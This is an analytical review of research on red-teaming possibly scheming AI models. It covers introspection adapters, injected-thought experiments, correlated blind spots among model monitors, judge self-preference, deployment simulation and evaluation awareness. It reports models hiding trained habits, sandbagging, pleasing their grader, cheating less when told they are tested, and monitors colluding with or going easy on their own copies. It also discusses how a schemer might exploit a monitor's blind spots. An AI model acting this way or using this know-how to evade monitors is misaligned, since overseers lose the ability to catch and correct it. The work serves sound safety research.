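A red team usually won't know which habit it is looking for. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, built a tool for this situation. They made several hundred variants of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known habit, such as playing down fire risks or adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single small set of extra weights that, when added to any of these variants, made it describe its own habit. Testers could then add the same weights to a new variant whose habit they didn't know.

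Researchers tested the add-on on 56 models that had hidden habits and additional training not to admit to them. With the add-on, 50 of the 56 described their habit correctly at least some of the time. An AI agent investigating the models identified the habit 59% of the time when it used the add-on, compared with 53% for the next best tool. The add-on also detected that two models were deliberately hiding their abilities, which ten earlier methods had failed to detect reliably. Those two mentioned holding back in 33% of their answers with the add-on, but comparable models that weren't holding back also did so in about 16% of theirs.

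Two of the results are less encouraging for detecting a schemer. Shenoy and colleagues tested a model trained to have 52 related habits, all serving the concealed aim of pleasing the system that scored it. With the add-on, the model reported 16 of the habits, up from 2, but never mentioned the aim. They also tested two habits that were already present in the original model, and therefore in every variant used to train the add-on. The rate of correct reports fell from 22% and 26% to 8% and 10%. If a model acquired a scheming tendency in its main training, all the variants made from it would probably share it, which is the harder case.

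The method is also inconsistent. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested such an add-on on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, one of them a control with no hidden habit. Its report rate ranged from zero to 100% across versions, so a failure to report a hidden habit is weak evidence that the model has none.

### Noticing an injected thought

The experiments described so far concern the lasting effects of training, while *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, tests whether a model can notice its current internal states. A model can imitate introspection without doing any, because it has read many descriptions of people examining their own thoughts. Lindsey therefore altered the model's internal state and checked whether it noticed the change.

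Lindsey first found the pattern of internal activity that stands for a concept. He asked the model to talk about a word such as "dust", recorded its activity just before it answered, and subtracted its average activity for other words, which left a pattern specific to dust. He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on some trials, and asked whether it detected one. While the model read the question and wrote its answer, he added the dust pattern to its activity at one layer.

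A trial counted as a success only if the model said that it noticed an injected thought, named the right concept and gave a coherent response. It also had to report the injection before it used the word for that concept. Otherwise, it could have inferred the injection from what it had already written, such as an unprompted mention of dust.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The injections also didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so they weren't simply making it more agreeable. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything after the pattern for "ocean" was injected, but added that the ocean remained calm.

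Singh and colleagues object that this design can't distinguish a model that detects tampering from one that detects only that something is unusual, because both would answer yes on the same trials. They added a third kind of trial, called "gaslight", in which they leave the model's activity unchanged but tell it at length in the prompt that it is obsessed with a concept and must bring it up. Four open models often reported an injected thought on these trials. Gemma 3 27B did so 48.5% of the time, although it reported only 10.9% of the real injections. A fifth model, Qwen2.5-72B, almost never reported an injection of any kind.

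The gaslight trials are a little unfair when the model can answer only "injected" or "not injected", because "injected" is arguably the better answer after a page of orders to think about sushi. Singh and colleagues therefore ran a version with a third option, "someone manipulated the prompt". The models still couldn't tell the cases apart. Llama 3.1 70B did about as well as chance, and Qwen3-32B mostly said that nothing had happened. Claude remains untested, because only Anthropic can inject patterns into it. Singh and colleagues conclude that passing Lindsey's test isn't enough to show that models can introspect, but they don't claim that models can't.

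Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, accept that models detect injected concepts but question whether they know which concept was injected. They tested two open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected up to 53.9% of injections but named the right concept in at most 13.9% of trials. Neither model raised a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama). When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. If it had some sense of the content, its wrong guesses should have been close to the right answer.

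Two further results also suggest that the model detects a disturbance and reports it, but names the right concept only if the continuing injection pushes it toward the word. When the injection stopped before the model began to answer, Qwen detected about as many injections as before but mentioned the right concept much less often. Its correct guesses also came later in the answer than its wrong ones.

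Even the detection is less reliable than the lack of false alarms suggests. At one of the settings where the effect was most robust, Qwen also reported 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald think some real detection remains. At many other layers, the model was as likely to report an injection in a different model as in itself.

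Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied how detection works in Gemma 3 27B. They found components that push the model toward answering "no" by default, and a much larger number of weak signals that suppress those components when something unusual is present. Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's findings. A model that has had only its initial training on text can't detect injections, since it claims to detect one about 40% of the time whether or not there is one. The ability appears after the later stage of training in which models learn to prefer better answers over worse ones.

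Macar and colleagues also found that the model detects more injections than it reports. At a moderate injection strength, it reported 10.8% of them. When they removed the internal pattern that makes models refuse requests, it reported 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Training one small adjustment to the model raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts it hadn't been trained on, with no false alarms. As with the triggers, researchers with access to the network could bring out an ability that ordinary questioning did not reveal.

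None of this gives a schemer much knowledge that the testers lack. The testers do the injecting, so they know more about it than the model does, but they might not know that the model has noticed. Testers sometimes write the opening of a model's reply for it, and a model that recognized the words as not its own could infer that it was in a test. Lindsey saw signs of such recognition. When he put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply, the model said in the next turn that the word was an accident. When he had also injected the concept of bread beforehand, it accepted the word as intentional. But models do much worse at noticing injections without a warning. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 trials looked like introspection, and a deployed model wouldn't be asked even that question.

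### Explaining internal activity

Other researchers have asked models to read their own internal activity without changing it. Singh and colleagues reexamined one such experiment, by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), in which a model sorts sentences into two groups according to how its own network responded to them. The model did this well after seeing examples, but it didn't need any knowledge that a reader of the sentences would lack. A simple classifier that saw only the words, before the network had processed them, did as well or better. When Singh and colleagues changed the task so that the groups were unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell nearly to what it would have been if the model had always chosen the larger group.

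*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of privileged access to internal activity. It studies features, which are patterns in a network's activity that each tend to appear in response to one kind of text, such as the names of cities. Li and colleagues took features of Llama 3.1 8B that already had descriptions and trained several models to produce the description when given the pattern itself as input. They then tested the models on features left out of the training and on a less familiar input, the network's whole activity at one point in a text, which mixes many features.

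| Model giving the explanation | Known kind of feature | Unfamiliar activity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the model under study | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, the previous release | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with help in translating the patterns | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, without that help | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
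| Llama 3.1 8B with no training in explaining | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The first column of scores is a judge's rating, out of 100, of how well the explanation matches the existing description. The second is a correlation, multiplied by 100, that measures how well the explanation predicts where the pattern appears in real text.

Llama explained its own features better than Qwen explained them, scoring 76.2 to Qwen's 70.3, and the gap was much wider on unfamiliar activity. There, even an untrained Llama scored twice as high as the trained Qwen, though this counts only the best of the untrained Llama's five attempts. Llama also learned faster, reaching 71% of its final score on known features with less than 1% of the training data, while Qwen reached 35% of its own, lower final score.

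But the previous release and the chat version explained Llama 3.1 8B about as well as it explained itself, so any model whose internal activity is organized in nearly the same way seems to have the advantage. Sharing a developer isn't enough. The 70-billion-parameter Llama comes from the same release and is far more capable, but it did worse than Qwen until Li and colleagues gave it a head start in converting the small model's patterns into its own. With that help, it did better than Qwen on both measures. Much of an outsider's disadvantage therefore comes from the difficulty of translating these patterns, which testers can work on.

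Singh and colleagues similarly see the model's advantage in this kind of result as a consequence of how networks are built, which is not evidence of a special ability to look inward. A model's computations already run on its own internal patterns, while another model must first learn to convert them.

The conclusion about relatives covers only part of the study. Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer would change if part of its internal activity were replaced with activity from another input, and how it would change if a hint planted in the question were removed. Qwen's predictions were exactly right 64.0% of the time on the first task and 83.4% on the second, compared with 54.1% and 58.1% for a Llama trained on the same data. The study doesn't show whether a close relative of Qwen would have matched it on these tasks too, because none was tested.

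The advantage extends to closely related models, which matters a good deal for a red team. A developer that suspects one of its models of scheming could train a related model, such as the base model or an earlier checkpoint, to explain internal patterns, then record the suspected model's activity and have the related model describe it. The suspected model wouldn't have to cooperate or even know, so it couldn't block the method by refusing to say what it knows about itself.

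Using a related model to read a suspect model's internal activity has only been tried on small models with no reason to hide anything, and mostly on features that researchers could already describe. It is unknown how well this would work on a plan, or on a goal spread over many features. The related model also has to be trustworthy. If the concern is the suspect's last round of training, a version from before that round is a safer choice, but if the problem goes back to the base model, the earlier version may have it too. A model similar enough to read the suspect's activity may also make some of the same mistakes.

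## Blind spots shared within a model family

The easiest monitor for a developer to use is another of its own models. A model from the same family is good at explaining the monitored model's internal activity, but it may be bad at catching that model's errors. The two have learned from much of the same text, and they may also have started as copies of one base model and gone through similar later training. If both learned the same mistake about which coding practices are secure, one could write vulnerable code and the other could approve it.

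A red team also has to worry that a scheming model could tell from its own blind spots what its monitor will miss. Related models make many of the same mistakes, though unrelated models also share more mistakes than one might expect. It is much less clear whether a model can know which mistakes it shares with a monitor.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Two models have correlated errors if they go wrong on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Simple agreement is a poor measure of this, because two accurate models agree most of the time just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore adjust for accuracy:

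similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

They apply this to multiple-choice questions. Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option. To calculate it, they multiply the two models' probabilities for each option, add up the products, and average the sums over all questions. Chance agreement is the figure for two unrelated models that are equally accurate and spread their wrong answers evenly. If every question has m options, then

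chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. Suppose there are four options and both averages are 80%. Chance agreement is then 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. If the observed agreement is 0.80, the similarity is about 0.42. A similarity of 0 would mean that the models agree no more than their accuracy explains.

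*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, the average was 60%, while random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. For 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, it was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

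Kim and colleagues then estimated how much various characteristics of a pair of models add to this agreement.

| Characteristic of the pair | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

Models that share a developer or an architecture make more similar errors. On Helm, however, accuracy matters much more, so two very accurate models from different companies tend to share more errors than two average models from the same one. Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, which was stronger in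 models that had been further trained to follow instructions.

A monitor from another developer may share many of the same blind spots. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions that had since been settled. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

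That figure probably overstates how much the models share particular misconceptions. Two forecasters who answered every question with roughly 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors, because both would be too low whenever the event happened and too high whenever it didn't. Spiro also tested only one model per developer, so the study can't show how much higher the correlation would be within a family.

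Judging tasks, which are closer to monitoring, provide similar evidence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine leading models from seven families judge how two statements relate, such as whether one follows from the other. Together, the nine judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones would have. The best single judge did at least as well as the whole panel.

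Using a second model from a different family still helps somewhat. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested whether a second model could correct a first that had been misled by a cue such as an appeal to authority. When both models came from the same family, accuracy on the authority questions rose from 66.5% to 74.0%. A cross-family pair did better on three of the four biases tested, but the best partner depended on the bias.

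### What shared misses do to a second monitor

Safety engineers faced this problem long before language models. In the 1980s, some hoped to make critical software reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and combining the outputs by vote. The plan relied on the versions failing independently. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why they generally won't, even if the teams never communicate.

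Their argument carries over to monitors. Let θ(x) be the share of all the monitors a developer might use that would miss a harmful action x. If the developer picks two of them at random, the chance that both miss that particular action is θ(x)². Averaging over all harmful actions gives

P(both miss) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the result we would get if the two monitors' misses were independent. The variance measures how much harder some actions are to catch than others. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every action is equally hard to catch. So whenever some actions are harder for monitors in general to catch, two monitors will both miss the same action more often than their separate miss rates suggest.

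Suppose an AI takes 1,000 harmful actions and each monitor misses 100 of them. In one case, the misses are independent. In the other, every monitor misses the same 50 actions, and each monitor's other 50 misses fall independently among the remaining 950.

| | One monitor misses | Two both miss | Three all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All misses independent | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 50 misses common to every monitor | 100 | about 53 | about 50 |

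In the second case, each monitor has a 50/950 chance, or about 5.3%, of missing any one of the 950 other actions. Two monitors are expected to both miss 950 × (50/950)², or about 2.6, of these actions, plus the common 50, for a total of about 53. The formula gives the same answer, since the squared mean of 0.01 and the variance of about 0.043 add up to about 0.053. The second monitor would catch 90 of the first one's misses if the two were independent, but here it catches only about 47. A third monitor adds almost nothing because every monitor misses the common 50.

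Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases, and 23 versions succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 cases, at least two versions failed, which is about ten times as many cases as their individual failure rates would produce if failures were independent. In two cases, eight versions failed together.

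Some of the common faults came from similar misunderstandings of geometry or computer arithmetic. They appeared in programs from both universities, so separating the programmers hadn't prevented them. Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs.

Deliberately choosing different methods can help more than keeping the authors apart. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, describe a later version of the model in which the two programs come from different methods, A and B:

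P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A × mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is large if the same cases are hard for both methods. It is negative if cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then does better than two independent methods would. For monitors, changing developer helps only to the extent that it lowers the covariance. If the change cut the common misses in the example from 50 to 20, both monitors would miss about 27 of the same actions, roughly half as many as before but still far more than the 10 expected under independence.

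A developer will get this number wrong only if it multiplies the two monitors' miss rates. If it runs both monitors on the same 1,000 actions, it will find the 53 actions that both miss.

### Whether models go easy on their relatives

A monitor might also be too lenient toward a related model because it favors that model's way of writing. Researchers have studied this mainly in model judges, which score or rank other models' answers. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier work. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) showed that GPT-4 could recognize its own text and linked this ability to a preference for that text. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) traced the preference to familiarity, because judges favor text they can easily predict.

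A judge may rank its own answer first simply because that answer is the best, so Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, compared different judges' rankings of the same answer:

bias = average rank given by the other judges − rank given by the model that wrote the answer

Eight current models each answered 620 questions from doctors, then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It shrank slightly when the models were told which model wrote each answer, which suggests that they were responding to something in the answers, such as style.

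Ansari and colleagues also found a bias of 1.27 places toward answers from the judge's own family. But this average includes each model's ranking of its own answers, so it doesn't show whether models favor other models in their family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of older open models and never had a model judge its own answers. A family's answers did between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points better with a judge from the same family than with the other judges. Text from a judge's own family was also about twice as predictable to that judge, word by word. Adjusting for this shrank the family effect by 61%, which fits the familiarity explanation but doesn't prove it.

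Other studies found no evidence that judges favor models from their own family. *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to people in crisis, used three judges to score 25 models. One judge, Llama 4 Maverick, appeared to favor its own family, but it scored every model generously, and the apparent favoritism disappeared once the researchers corrected for that. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also found no family preference in any of the three families it checked.

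In *aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of psychological safety in chatbots, a Gemini judge gave its own family's answers an average score of 4.14, while judges from two other families gave the same answers 3.16. General leniency could explain part of this gap, since the Gemini judge flagged 9.7% of crisis responses as failures, compared with 30.8% for the Claude judge. A stricter threshold may be enough to correct a monitor that is too lenient toward all models, but the developer may need a different monitor if it is lenient only toward models in its own family.

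Together, the results suggest that some judges modestly prefer models from their own family. This is limited evidence that they would miss sabotage, because most of them were comparing the quality of ordinary answers. A judge that slightly prefers a related model's medical advice might still notice if that model deleted a backup.

In a setup closer to monitoring, Khullar and colleagues had models rate the safety and correctness of actions such as code changes, keeping the action the same but varying where it appeared. When the user supplied the code in a fresh conversation, GPT-5's ratings separated working from failing code almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the code in the same response. In another test, a monitor was five times as likely to approve a code change that followed malicious instructions if the change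 appeared as its own work. Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect.

This bias is therefore mostly a problem when a model checks its own work in the same conversation. A separate monitor that reads the actions in a fresh conversation should largely avoid it, even if the monitor is a copy of the same model.

### Traits that pass through training data

Related models can also come to share a trait through later training. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a "teacher" model with some trait, such as an obsession with cats, writes something unrelated, such as sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes picks up the obsession, although the numbers never mention cats. In their experiments, this happened only if the teacher and student came from the same base model.

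Researchers dispute the cause of subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. But some of the original results came from OpenAI models, and outsiders can't easily check this explanation for those results because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

The effect gives developers a reason to be careful about training a monitor on text from the model it will watch, at least if the two share a base. The monitor could pick up a trait that nobody would find by reading the training data. Being in the same family isn't enough to cause this, because the monitor has to train on the model's output. Even if a trait does spread this way, the model may not know that it has the trait or that the monitor trained on its text.

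### Sharing a blind spot and knowing about it

Suppose a model and its monitor both believe that an insecure coding practice is safe. The model may use the practice and the monitor may approve it, creating a real vulnerability. But the model can't have chosen it as an attack, because it didn't know the practice was unsafe. Developers should worry about such accidents, but such accidents don't strengthen a schemer's best attack.

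To use a blind spot on purpose, the model would have to know that the action is harmful and that this monitor, with the information it has, would let the action pass. It would also have to know, or correctly guess, which monitor is watching. Having learned from the same text as the monitor does not guarantee that the model knows any of this.

If a scheming model knows that an action is harmful, it doesn't fully share the monitor's blind spot. A monitor from the same family that sees the same action is likely to recognize the harm too, so their similarity makes the scheming model easier to catch. The scheming model may still see harm that the monitor can't, for instance because it is more capable or knows its own plan. But those advantages would also help it against a monitor from another family.

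In a harder case, both models know that something is harmful but tend to overlook it when they read quickly. A model that had introduced such a flaw would know it was there, but a related monitor might miss it. To count on that, the model would need to know that it tends to overlook flaws of that kind, and then infer that the monitor does too. Blandfort and Pawar tested models on their own habits and found that they had almost no knowledge of them.

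A model might not need to know the habit if it could predict the monitor's judgment of an action from its own. This is the best argument that a schemer benefits from sharing a family with its monitor, since related models should judge actions more alike than unrelated ones. But the results from Khullar and colleagues suggest that the model's own judgment would often mislead it. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when the leak was its own action. A model that relied on the 0 would expect to get away with an action that a copy of itself would flag in a fresh conversation. It is unknown whether a model would predict better if it deliberately imagined the monitor's position.

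None of these studies asked a model to predict which harmful actions a related monitor would miss. Researchers could test this directly by following the design that Binder and colleagues used for self-prediction. They would give the suspect model and an unrelated model the same record of the monitor's verdicts, then have both predict the monitor's verdicts on new actions. The results would be evidence that the suspect model had extra knowledge from its resemblance to the monitor only if it did clearly better than the unrelated model.

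Even then, that knowledge might not be private, because the testers could put the same questions to another member of the family.

Deliberate collusion differs from a shared blind spot because the monitor sees the harm and keeps quiet. Khullar and colleagues note that earlier work has suggested a scheming monitor might recognize an action as the work of another copy of itself and choose not to report it. It might also report honestly whenever it suspected a test, which would make its measured miss rate worthless. This is a strong reason not to have a suspect model monitor its own copies, even if their errors turned out to be uncorrelated.

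### What testers can measure for themselves

Testers can find an honest monitor's blind spots more easily than most other things a schemer might know, because they can run the monitor on thousands of actions they know to be harmful and count the ones it misses. A deployed model rarely gets such practice, and each failed attempt may expose it.

Researchers already routinely measure how often monitors miss misbehavior. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tested monitors from several families and found miss rates from below 10% to about 70%. Two versions of the same small Qwen model, one that reasons in writing before it answers and one that doesn't, had markedly different miss rates. Knowing a monitor's family therefore doesn't replace measuring the particular monitor in use.

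Testers can also find blind spots that every family shares. *OSReward* (2026) studied judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Every judge's most common error was accepting an unfinished task as finished, which accounted for at least 48% of its mistakes. The researchers could find this weakness without a scheming model because they knew which tasks were unfinished and could compare the judges' decisions against that. A red team that knows of such a weakness can use it in its own attacks.

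The count is accurate only if the labels are, however. If testers use a related model to decide which actions were harmful, the results omit the misses that both models share. In the earlier example with 50 shared misses, a second monitor used to label the actions would flag only 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones. The first monitor would appear to miss 50 of those 900, or about 5.6%, when its true miss rate is 10%.

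Kim and colleagues saw the same effect on exam questions. When they used one model's answers as the answer key, the model overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because it marked their wrong answers correct whenever it had made the same errors. Testers can avoid this by planting the harmful actions themselves, so they know the right labels from the start.

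The test also has to match the way the developer will use the monitor. Khullar and colleagues found that models judged fixed examples written by someone else more reliably than actions they had just taken. A developer that tests a self-checking model only on such examples will therefore overestimate how safe it is.

A miss rate covers only the kinds of harm that somebody thought to include, so the choice of test cases remains a gap. People may overlook some of the same things as models that learned from their writing. Spiro found that the three models tended to be most biased on the same subjects as human forecasters had been before ChatGPT's release, with a correlation of 0.87. The comparison covered only five subject areas, so the match could be chance. If it holds more widely, human testers might leave out cases that their monitor would miss, making the measured miss rate too low. A schemer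 that had learned from the same writing would benefit only if it had noticed what both the testers and the monitor had overlooked.

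## What only the real deployment shows

Testers usually measure a monitor's miss rate in a setting they built themselves. A deployed model works with real files, tools and people. It may recognize whether a situation is a test, know facts about the real setting, and learn more of them while it works. Each of these calls for a different response.

| What the model knows | Example | What a red team can do about it |
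|---|---|---|
| Whether the situation is a test | The code has years of untidy history, so it is probably real | Assume that the model knows |
| Facts about the real setting | Which tools it has, whose data it can read and what it may change | Copy them, given access to the real system |
| What it picks up while working | One team checks changes less carefully than another | Imitate the live setting as well as possible |

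Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. A schemer that knows a situation is real can choose when to attack, but this knowledge doesn't make the attack more likely to work. A red team can allow for it by assuming that the model will behave well until it is deployed, and by telling whoever plays the attacker that the setting is real. Evaluation awareness is a bigger problem when testers have the suspect model itself play the attacker, because the model may attack badly on purpose.

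Knowing facts about the setting, such as what it can reach, can help an attacker choose a more effective plan. Testers with access to the real system can copy those facts into the test or give the attacker a list. The knowledge a model gains during deployment is the hardest to reproduce, because it depends on how live systems and people respond.

### Copying a deployment

OpenAI has tested how well a developer can copy its own deployment before releasing a model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call the five-step method deployment simulation.

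1. The researchers take a random sample of real conversations with a model already in service and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
4. A grading model with fixed instructions counts how often each known kind of misbehavior occurs. That rate is the forecast.
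5. After the release, the researchers apply the same grading to the new model's real conversations and compare the results.

Researchers analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, from four deployments of GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, from sexual content to deceiving a user about tool use. For the newest model, GPT-5.4, they made their final forecasts after its release but before looking at the real results.

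Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, forecasting 2 cases when there was 1 is as large an error as forecasting 200 when there were 100. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The correlation is high partly because the rates varied widely, from less than 1 to more than 100 per 100,000 replies, so even a method that could only tell common misbehavior from rare misbehavior would score well.

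Assuming that each rate stays the same as with the previous model is a harder baseline to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat it in 11 of 20 categories but was no better on average. The simulation did better where rates had changed, coming closer than the baseline in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rate had moved by a factor of at least 1.5. It also correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in banned content over three releases, while OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts chosen for their difficulty, got 7 right.

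The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They already knew about this behavior, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, and their audit would have caught it before that model's release.

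To find out where such errors came from, they also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. Call the original forecast F, the rate among these rewritten replies S, and the real rate R. Then

F / R = (F / S) × (S / R)

F and S come from the same model in the same copied environment, so F / S isolates the effect of using conversations from an older model. S and R come from the same model and the same kind of conversations, so S / R isolates the effect of using the copied environment instead of the real one. The two errors can partly cancel.

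The largest errors came mainly from an imperfect copy of the deployment environment. With a perfect copy, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software serving real users, and they have since fixed this.

This is partly good news, because engineers can repair an imperfect copy more easily than they can predict what users will ask next. But the developer was copying its own product, faced no adversary, and knew which behavior to count, and it still underestimated the rate 21-fold. A red team that rebuilds someone else's system from a description should expect larger gaps, and it can't check its estimate against a real rate until after the release.

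Deployment simulation measures how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, not how often an attack succeeds. A schemer might misbehave only when a rare opportunity comes up, and a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. Old conversations also lack any tools or permissions that the new model will be the first to receive. In a post on how it measures alignment, OpenAI describes using AI auditors to search for rare failures of this kind.

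### Whether a model can spot the copy

Replaying real conversations removes most of the signs that a model is in a test. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2. They had a separate copy of the model judge whether each exchange was a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone might be grading or watching the model.

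| Setting | Reader judged it a test | Model wrote that it was in an alignment test | Model's reasoning showed metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for gaming a scoring rule | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| A public coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The reader relied largely on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named something like "solution". When it misjudged real use, the users were mostly trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

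The conversations in this comparison came from GPT-5.2's own deployment. In a forecast made before release, the earlier replies would come from an older model, and the new model might notice that it hadn't written them. Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to notice this about an inserted word in Lindsey's experiments.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result depends on the state of files and services outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems would risk the harm the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model make up the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with the company's coding agent, Codex.

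They then showed a judge, built on GPT-5.4, one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. When the simulator had no extra help, the judge chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the researchers gave the simulator the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge that couldn't tell the two apart would choose the simulated version 50% of the time.

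A more capable model might still find differences that GPT-5.4 missed. OpenAI warns in its post on measurement that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can reveal that an environment is artificial, and that the next generation of models may easily identify an environment that looked realistic to the previous one. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that its latest release, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

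### What recognition does to behavior

When an audit finds bad behavior, Anthropic asks whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use, and whether the model would act the same way there. The usual fear about the second question is that models behave better when they know they are being tested.

Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI found the reverse in a study published on November 3, 2026. They compared how often coding agents respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from anonymized records of real Codex use. All six models respected warnings more often in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to the news site Infobae. This suggests the test made the models look less safe than they were.

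The models wrote that they were in an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. What they thought the test was measuring made a large difference. Models respected warnings in 46.1% of attempts overall, and in 61.3% of the attempts where they guessed correctly that they should. The rate was only 22.8% when they guessed that the test was about prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material a model reads. A model that mistakes a warning for such an attack may think that the right answer is to ignore it.

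Hsu and Arnesen matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample. The attempts with wrong guesses may also have differed from those with right guesses in other ways. The test was still somewhat useful, since OpenAI reports that models that scored better on it tended to do better in real use.

A small experiment later that month found the pattern people usually fear, in which a model behaves better when it is told it's being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a honeypot, a task with a tempting way to cheat built into it. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and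 53% with it.

peralice calls the work very tentative. The comparison used one environment and the line that seemed most likely to have an effect. Other observations point the same way, though. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs over a wider set of honeypots, about a third of the rate for Claude Opus 5.5, yet it exploited weaknesses in an ordinary benchmark task where nobody had laid a trap. It may have learned to avoid things that look like traps more than it has learned not to cheat.

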